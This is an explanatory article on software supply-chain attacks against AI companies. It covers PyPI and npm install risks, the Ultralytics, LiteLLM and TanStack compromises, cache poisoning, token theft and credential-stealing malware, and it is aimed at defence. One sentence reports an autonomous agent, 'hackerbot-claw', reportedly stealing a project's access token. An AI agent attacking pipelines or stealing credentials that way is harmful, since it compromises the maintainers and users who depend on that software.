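# Software supply-chain attacks on AI companies and the risks of relying on one vendor

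## What is an AI company's software supply chain?

A company's software supply chain is all the code, services and hardware that its products need and other people make or run. An AI company's chain includes the open-source code its training and serving systems run on, the sites from which it downloads that code, and the automated systems that build its products. It also includes suppliers that most software firms never deal with, such as companies that recruit people to grade a model's answers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the company through one of these suppliers.

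*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines the supply chain more narrowly, as the software components that produce, transform, store and serve an AI system's data, models and other files, from the first data collection to the final answer in production. This definition works well for counting components, but it leaves out contractors and hosting firms as organisations with their own staff and passwords. Breaches in 2025 and 2026 came through both kinds of organisation.

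### One install command

Suppose a developer at an AI company types `pip install` and the name of a library. pip is the standard installer for Python, the language of most AI code. The library is a dependency, meaning software by somebody else that the developer's program needs. pip downloads it from a package registry, a public download site for code packages. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Anyone can publish on either. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day. The staff don't vet packages beforehand, but they remove malware when they learn of it.

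By default, pip installs the newest compatible version of a package. Developers can prevent this by pinning the dependency, which means fixing it to an exact version or file fingerprint, but many don't. When attackers got malicious versions of the LiteLLM package onto PyPI in March 2026, PyPI compared downloads during the attack with the normal rate and estimated that 40–50% of installs were taking the latest version. pip's *Secure installs* warns that pip also doesn't check by default whether anyone tampered with the download on the way.

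The library depends on other libraries, which have dependencies of their own. All of these are called transitive dependencies. pip installs each one automatically, before the library that depends on it, and the developer may never learn its name.

All of this code is written by strangers, and installing it can let it run on the developer's machine. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes four ways this happens. If the package arrives as source code, pip runs the publisher's build program during installation. A ready-built package (a "wheel") is only unpacked at that stage, but its code can run later, when a program imports the library. The other two ways use startup files, which a package can supply and Python processes every time it starts, so their code runs even if the developer never uses the library. The Python project has agreed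 to stop running code in one of the two kinds of startup file, but versions up to 3.17 will still run it. npm has moved faster to limit code that runs during installation. Under the defaults described in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has allowed them, though the dependency's code still runs when a program imports it.

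Whenever the code runs, it has the same permissions as the developer, so it can read the developer's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to systems. These include SSH keys for logging in to other machines, keys to cloud accounts and AI models, and tokens for publishing packages. Many are stored in plain files or in environment variables, the settings that a program inherits when it starts. pip builds source packages in a separate environment, but the build program can still read files elsewhere on the disk.

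### The release pipeline

The same install command also runs automatically in release pipelines. A release pipeline (developers usually say CI/CD) is the system that tests, builds and publishes software, and it often downloads its dependencies afresh on each run. It also tends to hold credentials that give more access than any one developer's. Cesarano and Monperrus list credentials for package registries, model registries, stores of ready-to-run software images and production clusters. They point out that one pipeline at an AI company may publish Python packages, export model files and deploy the live service's settings.

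On 31 March 2026, a workflow OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used library. The workflow had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that ChatGPT Desktop and Codex come from OpenAI. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, given the timing and order of the steps in the job. It replaced the certificate anyway and made all its Mac users update. It reported no evidence that anyone had reached user data or altered its software. These are OpenAI's own findings, though it hired an outside forensics firm. The root cause was that the workflow referred to a component by a movable label instead of an exact fingerprint and had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks package versions published less than a chosen number of hours or days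 ago.

Pipelines also matter to attackers because pipelines publish packages. With a stolen publishing token, an attacker can put out a poisoned release, which is a malicious version of a genuine package under its real name. That release steals more tokens from the people and pipelines that install it, and some of those tokens can be used to publish other packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields credentials.

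### History: December 2022 and December 2024

PyTorch, a framework for building and training models, releases test builds every night. In December 2022 the Linux builds needed a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. Somebody registered a package with the same name on PyPI. PyTorch later explained that PyPI took precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got that package instead. When a program imported it, the package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. PyTorch does not import the package by default, and the stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI. According to Wiz (2022), a security vendor, the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said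 the data was gone, but there is only the creator's word for that. This was an impostor package rather than a poisoned release, since nobody had altered the genuine one.

Two years later, attackers altered a genuine package, Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads at the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Between 4 and 7 December 2024 they published four poisoned releases, the first of which fetched a cryptocurrency miner. They got in through a flaw in the release pipeline that somebody had already reported. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reconstructs what followed. The attackers planted code in the build cache, a store of files that the pipeline reuses between runs, so that the project's own pipeline built and published the malware. For the later releases they used an old PyPI token, apparently left over from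 before the project adopted trusted publishing, in which the pipeline gets a short-lived token instead of using a stored password or key. Investigators could tell the two rounds apart because only the first carried provenance attestations, signed records of which source code and pipeline produced a package. Those attestations were accurate, even though the releases contained malware. The exposure window, the time between publication and removal, ranged from about one hour to about twelve, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Users raised the alarm. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes developers asking why the package on PyPI differed from the public source, and other projects finding the miner in their own applications. GitHub, whose pipeline service Ultralytics used, did not stop less trusted workflows from altering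 caches that they share with others until June 2026.

### The layers that are particular to AI

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the AI supply chain into data acquisition, model training, inference (running the finished model) and a shared substrate of containers, pipelines and monitoring tools. To estimate its size, they examined 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, about 392 million lines of code in all. Transitive dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. Companies don't necessarily run this exact stack, and the count omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ code, so the figures indicate only rough scale. The more useful finding is probably that the substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, because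 one compromised component there can reach data, training and inference at once.

The open-source count says little about bought-in services. For those there is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, though in general terms. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) covers gateways and serving tools. Put together, the layers look roughly like this:

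| Layer | Who controls it | What it holds or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Their maintainers; the registry can remove a bad release | Whatever the user or pipeline that runs them can read |
| AI gateways: software that sends requests to many model providers | Maintainers write it; the AI company often runs it | The keys for all those providers, and the requests passing through |
| Model-serving tools: software that loads a model and answers requests to it | Maintainers write it; the AI company or its host runs it | Model files, costly computing time, users' requests |
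| Model hubs: download sites for models, such as Hugging Face | The hub runs the site; outside uploaders supply the files | Model weights, their add-ons, sometimes code |
| Coding assistants | The vendor, and the authors of any add-ons | Source code and whatever else the developer lets them reach |
| Data contractors: companies that recruit people to produce or grade training data | The contractor | Training data and grading instructions |
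| Inference providers: companies that run models on their own machines for customers | The provider | Prompts and outputs, and the choice of model version |
| Clouds and chips | Cloud companies and hardware makers | Stored data and running jobs; drivers and firmware |

Gateways stand out because they collect keys by design. The gateway LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Serving tools are a more ordinary problem. *Securing the AI Agent* describes them as young, fast-changing and often run outside hardened environments. If an operator leaves a server without a password, anyone who finds it can use up its computing time or copy its models, and with some workflow tools can run code on the machine. People have made the same mistakes with databases for decades, but there are many more places to make them with serving tools.

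Coding assistants can read files and run commands, and they are steered partly by plain text, including add-ons called skills. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out that a signature can prove a skill's files are intact but not what their wording will make a model do. With data contractors, a company depends on people as much as code, because the instructions and the choice of graders shape the labels that a model learns from. Mercor, whose breach a later section covers, is one such contractor. NCSC New Zealand considers most hardware risks similar to those of any other computer, with extra exposure through the drivers and firmware of AI chips.

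### Why ordinary defences fit models and data poorly

Rebuilding ordinary software is a strong check for tampering, because an independent party using the same source and build environment should get an identical file. This check doesn't work for model training. Chip scheduling and number rounding vary between runs, and the differences compound over millions of steps, so two untampered runs of the same recipe produce different weights. A fingerprint can show that nobody has swapped the file since its publication, but it can't show that the training was clean. Signed attestations require trusting the signer, and an attacker inside the training cluster can get valid signatures for a backdoored model. Cesarano and Monperrus treat the LiteLLM attack as the software parallel, but PyPI traces that attack to an exposed token, and the first round of the Ultralytics attack seems a closer match.

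Version pinning also has gaps. A package manager records which library needs which version of another, but not that a small add-on to a model works properly only with the exact base model behind it, or that a search index is valid only with the model that encoded its documents. If a team changes one half of either pair, the system keeps running but its answers get worse. Dashboards still show healthy response times, so the team may not notice until complaints pile up.

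It can also be hard to trace a problem in a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand items of child sexual abuse material. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically.

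Most of this is reasoning from how the systems work, illustrated by a few incidents. Nguyen and colleagues instead studied what developers complain about. They used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, then analysed a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. Fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect, which agrees with Cesarano and Monperrus. However, both of the historical attacks above hit ordinary code, for which standard defences exist and work fairly well when people enable them.

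### Routes, harms and harm without an attacker

Poisoned releases, exploited flaws and breached vendors call for different responses. In a poisoned release, the company installs the malicious code itself, so updating promptly makes it more exposed. An exploited flaw is a bug or unsecured access point in legitimate software, which prompt updating can fix. PyPI therefore recommends waiting a few days before installing new versions, except for security fixes. When attackers breach a vendor, they take the customer's data or credentials from the vendor's systems. The customer may have nothing to patch and may depend on the vendor to learn of the breach. An attack can also combine these types, as the one on Ultralytics did when it began with a flaw in a pipeline and ended in poisoned releases.

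Security specialists classify the resulting harm as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adapts these terms to language models. Confidentiality covers user data, credentials, hidden prompts and training data. Integrity means that the model's behaviour, its outputs and the logs are still correct. Availability means that the service keeps working, and an attacker can damage it by running up the bill as well as by crashing machines. One harm can easily lead to another. For example, a leaked publishing token is a loss of confidentiality, and it also causes a loss of integrity if someone uses it to change a release.

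A company that relies on one vendor can suffer these harms without an attacker. The vendor can leak its customers' secrets by accident, for instance by leaving a configuration file full of keys on an open web server. It can also change a model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early case in which GPT-4's score on a test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and users had neither a public changelog nor a way to return to the earlier version. The figures are old and concern one narrow task, but customers face the same risk with any model the vendor can replace at will. A customer can undo changes to its own prompts and filters, which it tuned to the old model, but not the vendor's changes to the model. When the vendor retires a model, products that depend on it must change or stop working.

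Even a defence such as trusted publishing can add this kind of reliance, because it works only with certain pipeline services. Stéphane Robert objects on his blog that it ties the security of packages to two large providers. That slightly overstates the problem for Python, since PyPI accepts four. But a project that keeps its code on GitHub, builds it there and publishes using GitHub's tokens relies on one company for all three.

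## How do attackers publish malicious code under a trusted name?

A package registry can't verify who is behind an upload. It checks that the uploader has a valid credential for the package, then serves the new version to everyone who requests the latest one. To publish under a trusted project's name, an attacker therefore has to gain that project's publishing rights. In March 2026, attackers found LiteLLM's publishing token in its release pipeline. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, had no such token to steal, so in May attackers planted code where its release pipeline would run it. In October, another attacker published through LiteLLM's own pipeline.

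### LiteLLM in March: a token stolen through a security scanner

Trivy is Aqua Security's scanner for known flaws in code, container images and configuration files. Thousands of projects run it in their release pipelines through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub's pipeline service. Trend Micro, a security vendor, considers scanners unusually dangerous targets because they need to read so much of the system, including environment variables, configuration files and the memory of the machine that runs the job. A legitimate scanner also reads every file it can find, so a malicious one doesn't stand out.

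The attack on Trivy began in late February with a workflow that handled pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open one. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets when it tests an outsider's pull request, but Trivy's workflow used a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which gives the job the project's own permissions. That is safe only if the job never runs anything the outsider wrote, and PyPI advises maintainers to avoid the trigger because it is so hard to use securely. Somebody exploited a mistake in Trivy's setup to steal an access token belonging to aqua-bot, an account that Aqua used for automated work. Trend Micro attributes the theft to an account called MegaGame10418, while SOCRadar, another vendor, attributes it to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Both may be right, if the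 agent was using that account.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. According to SOCRadar, it did not replace them all at once, and some of the old access survived. Replacing credentials gradually is risky because an intruder who still has one that works may be able to use it to read the new ones. TeamPCP, the group behind the attacks that followed, used the surviving access to take over Trivy's release infrastructure.

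On 19 March the group released a poisoned version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group used aqua-bot to spread it through GitHub and Docker registries, and also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action. A tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code (a "commit"), and anyone with enough access to the repository can move it. Some projects had chosen an older version of trivy-action by its tag and could reasonably think they had pinned it, but they also got the attackers' code. Moving a tag does not affect a project that has pinned a commit's exact fingerprint.

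LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own pipeline. Within days of the attack, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer named three weaknesses that had let the scanner take LiteLLM's credentials (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it could pick up the poisoned one automatically. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a pipeline service, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The third weakness was that those secrets included long-lived credentials for PyPI and for publishing container images, stored in environment variables.

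Fixing any one of the three would probably have stopped this attack, but some of the fixes are more reliable than others. Pinning Trivy would have helped only until somebody updated the pin to a bad version. If the scanner had run in its own environment, even a malicious version would not have had access to the PyPI token. A scanner doesn't need to run in the same environment as a publishing credential, so sharing one looks like the worst mistake.

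Once the attackers had the token, they could upload to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's pipeline. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and, according to SOCRadar, version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported LiteLLM, while the malware in 1.82.8 could run whenever Python started. Nobody at LiteLLM had to approve the uploads, and the project's public source code did not change. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, but publishing tokens are designed to let machines upload without a person entering a code.

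LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the attackers might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI instead attributes the attack to an API token exposed through Trivy, and gives the same cause for an attack three days later on the package of Telnyx, a communications company. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also traces both attacks to the Trivy compromise, by way of a worm on npm and an attack on KICS, another security tool, made by Checkmarx.

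The attack did not affect LiteLLM users who ran the official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages, or those who installed from the source code, which the attackers had not changed. LiteLLM then compared the published files of 20 earlier PyPI versions with their source code, and all 20 matched. The same comparison would have exposed version 1.82.7, but PyPI doesn't run this check before a release goes live.

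### How long were the March releases available?

LiteLLM said the exposure window was about 40 minutes, while PyPI said it was two hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's advice to its users implies a window of more than five hours.

The longest figure, about five hours, is best read as a safety margin for people checking their records. LiteLLM told users to suspect any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March. It and PyPI had deleted the releases by 16:00, but PyPI had quarantined them well before that, and a quarantine blocks installation while staff investigate.

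The other two figures can't both be right, because each is meant to measure the time from upload to quarantine. PyPI's is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into an hour and 19 minutes from the upload to the first malware report, and another hour and 12 minutes to the quarantine. That puts the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. If the releases had been live for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have quarantined them before anyone reported them.

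The download count also suggests that the poisoned versions were available for about 152 minutes rather than 40. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of them and estimates LiteLLM's normal rate, for all versions together, at about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads average about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible if about half of installs take the latest version. Over 40 minutes, they would average almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions.

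This discrepancy could have caused companies to miss affected jobs. LiteLLM's notice included user-contributed scripts that search a company's pipeline records for jobs that installed the bad versions. By default, the scripts stop looking at 12:44 UTC, about 27 minutes before the quarantine by PyPI's timing, so a team that kept the default could have gone on using credentials that the attackers had stolen. Quarantine also doesn't remove existing copies. A container image built during the window still contains the malware until somebody rebuilds it.

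The releases might well have stayed up longer if the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 had not frozen a developer's computer. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware started a new Python process whenever it ran, and each new process set off the malware again. Snyk thinks the attackers did not intend this. The developer, McMahon, looked into LiteLLM after his computer ran out of memory and froze. He published his findings, which reached Reddit and Hacker News within the hour, and PyPI received 13 reports in all.

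The Telnyx releases stayed up longer, for three hours and 42 minutes, even though PyPI automatically quarantined them once enough trusted reporters had flagged them. It's hard to conclude much from two cases, but the time to discovery probably depends a good deal on how many people use a package and how clumsy its attackers are.

### TanStack in May: publishing without a stored token

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes. TanStack used trusted publishing, which PyPI had recommended to other projects after the March attacks, so it had no stored publishing token for the attackers to steal.

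In trusted publishing, the pipeline service gives a release job a short-lived, signed identity token that identifies the job's project and workflow. The job sends this token to the registry. If the project and workflow match those the maintainers registered, the registry lets the job publish for a short time.

To publish, the attackers needed to run their own code inside TanStack's release job while the token was valid. As outsiders, they could not edit that job, but they could open a pull request.

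TanStack's pipeline automatically tested the pull request, which ran the attackers' code. The test job did not have permission to publish anything, but it could write to the project's build cache, which the release job also used. The attackers' code put altered files in that cache.

When the release job next ran, it loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them as its own. This job was allowed to request an identity token. The attackers' code read that token from the memory of the machine running the job and used it to get permission from npm to publish. Because the code was running inside TanStack's release workflow, the request appeared to npm to come from that workflow.

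An attacker can get malicious code published under a project's name without having access to its release process. Some projects automatically run code submitted by outsiders in their build system. If that code can write to a cache that the release build later uses, an attacker can plant malicious files there, and the project will include them in its next official release.

Each part of TanStack's setup was fairly reasonable on its own. Maintainers want to test pull requests before merging them, caches save time and money, and short-lived tokens are safer than stored ones. But a job open to strangers shared a cache with a job that could publish. The Ultralytics attackers had used the same weakness 17 months earlier, and GitHub fixed it a month after the TanStack attack.

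PyPI argues that short-lived tokens are safer than stored ones because a thief has to use them immediately, whereas a stored token can be kept for months. But malware already running in the release job can use a short-lived token immediately, and these attackers published an average of 14 versions a minute.

The malicious TanStack packages also carried valid provenance attestations, which the attackers didn't need to forge because attestations rely on the same identity token as trusted publishing. A certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. The publishing tool then uses the certificate to sign a statement that the workflow, running from a given commit, produced a file with a given fingerprint. For the malicious packages, that statement was true. The attestation doesn't list everything else the job read while it ran, and here that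 included the altered cache.

PyPI values attestations partly because users can notice when a release arrives without the usual one. This can work against a thief who uploads from somewhere else, as the later Ultralytics releases showed. The malicious TanStack releases had the usual attestations, so users didn't get that warning.

Attackers hit other projects the same day as TanStack. Researchers at Aikido Security found a coordinated campaign, which they called Mini Shai-Hulud, that had published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the Python library of the AI developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM told its users it was unaffected, because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs that library.

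### LiteLLM in October: the company's own pipeline publishes the malware

By October, stealing a PyPI token was no longer enough to repeat the March attack on LiteLLM. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, reports that the company had adopted trusted publishing and moved releases into a separate repository. The company also signed its container images. An authorised engineer normally had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it.

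The attacker got in through a side project. According to the company's definitive account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), somebody at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for managing AI agents that write code. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

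Overwriting a commit removes it from the project's visible history but not from copies other people have made. GitHub may also keep showing the old commit to anyone who knows its identifier, and Jensen and Wang's post links to this one. Only revoking the key would have made the leak harmless, and the key kept working for 136 days.

On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token. The platform's agents needed a token to open pull requests, which requires few permissions. LiteLLM had given the platform a token from the account that owned its whole GitHub organisation, instead of a restricted token from a separate account. The attacker could now change all of the company's repositories. GitHub normally asks owners to prove their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that it doesn't do this when someone uses that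 type of token.

That evening the attacker added code to throwaway branches in two repositories. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the code and exposed the secrets it could access, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then deleted the records of both runs, but some evidence survived. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) presented it on the same evening that LiteLLM released its own account. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mostly for keys to AI model providers.

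The attacker first tried to take over the release process discreetly, by proposing a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The repository had strict rules on who could approve changes, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the rules and make the change. The pipeline now took its code from Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from that of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, only by a hyphen.

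The release still needed approval. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the device in the office, because it wanted to get releases and bug fixes out more often. For the time being any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had tokens from two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the timing to the minute, and Jensen and Wang add when the company found out:

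| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key in a public repository |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and takes the owner's GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker runs workflows that steal more tokens, and deletes the records minutes later |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection on the release repository and points it to the lookalike source |
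| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines version 1.107.0 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the malicious Docker images or pointed their tags to clean ones |

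The malicious code was available for an hour and 44 minutes on PyPI and two hours and 34 minutes in the Docker images. The release went out at 4:40 a.m. in California, and the images took longer to remove partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry.

The March attack did not affect Docker users, but this one did, and for longer than it affected PyPI users. The affected tags included `latest` and `main-stable`, so someone who requested the stable version could have received the malware. Customers on the private enterprise release were unaffected.

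*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. This is not a count of users, although it is sometimes reported as "tens of thousands of users". One pipeline can download the same package many times a day, and one download can end up on many machines. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

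The relaxed approval rule probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker held an owner's token and could have relaxed or removed the rule without LiteLLM's help. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to keep suspicious entries out of the audit logs. Under the usual rule, the attacker would have had to make one more conspicuous change, which might have alerted anyone watching the logs before dawn.

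According to the later account of the LiteLLM incident, the owner's token could both override the protection on the release repository and change who had to approve a release. Anyone who stole it could defeat both controls, so they were not independent. This makes it hard to accept the statement in LiteLLM's first incident report that the attacker had got past "multiple independent security controls". LiteLLM had stored the token in an experimental tool whose master key had been public.

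### What does a signature prove?

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff said they wanted users to be able to "independently verify that a release came from us". They expected this to protect users even if somebody stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials or altered a release after publication. This was a sensible response to the March attack, but in October LiteLLM said that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Checking the signature would only have confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM.

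The three attacks defeated different checks, and a user who looked at signatures would have had a different experience each time:

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Check defeated | What a signature or attestation would have told users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | A stored PyPI token | PyPI's check of the uploader's credential | Little, because LiteLLM was only starting to introduce signing |
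| TanStack, May | Code running inside the release job | npm's check of the job's identity | That the packages came from TanStack's release workflow, which was true |
| LiteLLM, October | The owner's token and two engineers' tokens | Repository protection and approval by two people | That the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, which was also true |

A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since somebody with the signing key signed it. A provenance attestation also ties the file to a pipeline and a commit. If LiteLLM's users had been able to require an attestation in March, a stolen PyPI token alone would not have been enough, and the attackers would have had to get into the pipeline that creates attestations. The October attacker managed something like this, but needed several stolen tokens and left traces eleven days before the release.

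Neither kind of record shows that the code is safe, that the pipeline used only the intended source code, or that the people whose accounts approved the release knew about it. For example, the check that LiteLLM recommends for its container images verifies that the signature matches the company's public key but does not inspect the image's contents.

An accurate attestation can also mislead users about where a release's code came from. Some projects, including LiteLLM by October, keep the release pipeline in one repository and the product's code in another. An attestation that identifies the pipeline's repository doesn't necessarily identify the one the pipeline fetched the code from. If an attacker pointed the pipeline to a lookalike of the code repository, a user could still see the expected repository name and never learn of the change.

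Comparing the package with the public source code is a more direct test. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) did this for the October release. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. One had an extra line in its build settings that added a folder of malware to the finished packages. The folder was not in the source archive or in any public LiteLLM commit, so that line would have been the only evidence of it for someone who read only the archive.

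The other four edits were harmless, and Singh found the same ones in LiteLLM's clean releases. A simple automatic check for differences would therefore have flagged the clean releases as well as the malicious one, and someone would still have had to read the fifth file and recognise that its extra line didn't belong.

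## What does a poisoned release do after installation?

Because pip only unpacks a ready-built package, the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 did nothing until something on the machine started it. Once running, the malware in most of the 2026 attacks did roughly the same things. It collected credentials, sent them to the attackers, then tried to reach other machines and left behind a second program that would keep running after somebody removed the package.

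### Starting with the library, or with Python itself

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in the part of the library that runs the gateway server. A machine that had the files but never loaded that part would not have run the malware, so Datadog Security Labs advises anyone investigating this version to concentrate on systems that loaded it. The malicious version of Mistral AI's Python library, mistralai 2.4.6, also did nothing until a program imported it.

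LiteLLM 1.82.8 used a startup file instead, so its malware ran alongside programs unrelated to LiteLLM. pip is a Python program, so using it to uninstall the bad version would usually have started the malware again.

This change probably exposed many more people, because LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of other packages. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says it could be installed through DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix, which are all tools for building or monitoring AI applications. A tool that uses LiteLLM only to send requests to models has little reason to load the gateway server, so the malware in 1.82.7 might never have run there, while the malware in 1.82.8 would have run the next time anyone used Python.

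Python reads the startup files of the installation it is running from. Many developers keep a separate environment for each project, and a startup file in one environment normally has no effect on the others. Accounts of these attacks often say that the file runs with every Python program on the machine, which is slightly too broad. The distinction matters less in a container or pipeline job, which often has only one environment.

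The October release had two startup files, one of each kind that Python supports. According to Singh, one ran a program that stole credentials and the other started a backdoor. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes startup hooks that led to credential theft and remote code loading. Using both kinds of file makes the malware harder to disable, because Python plans to stop running code in only one kind.

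| Poisoned release | What starts the malware | What an investigator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 (March) | A program loads the gateway server | Did anything load it? |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 (March) | Python starts in the same environment | Did Python run at all after installation? |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 (March) | A program imports the library | Did anything import it? |
| mistralai 2.4.6 (May) | A program imports the library | Did anything import it? |
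| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) | Python starts in the same environment | Did Python run at all after installation? |

These questions can be hard to answer weeks later, since few companies record every program that loads a library. Datadog advises separating machines that only had the package from machines that probably ran it, but not treating a machine as safe without proof that the malware never ran.

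Startup files can also expose an attack, because they run so often that a mistake soon becomes obvious. Version 1.82.8 was discovered because such a mistake set off runaway processes, which Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* calls an accidental fork bomb. The version whose malicious code ran only when someone loaded the gateway would probably have attracted less attention.

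### Collecting credentials and sending them out

The March malware searched the places where developers and pipelines usually keep credentials, including environment variables, SSH folders, cloud settings and command history. It also looked for database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Keeping secrets out of files would not have been enough to protect a company.

Pipeline services usually replace secrets with asterisks in their logs, but the real values are in the machine's memory while the job that uses them runs. SOCRadar reports that the malware read them from there. It could also request new credentials. Cloud companies let the machines they rent out get temporary keys from an internal service without a password, and malware on such a machine can make the same request. Datadog therefore tells victims to review everything the infected program could have read directly or fetched, including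 passwords in central secret stores.

The October malware collected much of the same data but targeted AI credentials more heavily. Singh found that it took browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the model-provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database. A company that had kept those keys out of its developers' environments could still have all of them stolen from the gateway.

Before sending the data, the March malware encrypted it with a newly generated key, then encrypted that key so that only the attackers could recover it. Investigators who had recorded the network traffic could see that data had left but could not read it. Victims therefore had to use what the infected machine could reach to work out what they might have lost. Datadog recommends replacing credentials in order of the damage an attacker could do with them, starting with those that can be used to publish code,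 control pipelines, read shared secrets or create new infrastructure.

The attackers tried to make the traffic look ordinary. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent data to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name. The tampered Trivy steps used an address with a misspelling of Aqua Security's name. If that connection failed and they found a suitable GitHub token, they created a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the stolen data there for the attackers to collect. The malware had already encrypted the data, so anyone else who found it probably couldn't have read it, although SOCRadar describes this as organisations leaking their secrets into public view.

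The Telnyx releases hid their credential-stealing code in a sound file. The package contained only a small program that downloaded this file, so somebody who inspected the package could find the downloader but would not have seen the code it fetched.

### Reaching other machines and staying

Many AI companies run their services on Kubernetes, which distributes containers across a group of machines called a cluster. A container often holds a token that lets it communicate with the system managing the cluster. If the March malware found a token, it tried to read secrets from the whole cluster and to start a new container on every machine, with full access to that machine's disk. If the token allowed this, one infected container could give the attackers control of the entire cluster. If the company had limited the token's permissions to what the original container needed, these attempts should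 have failed.

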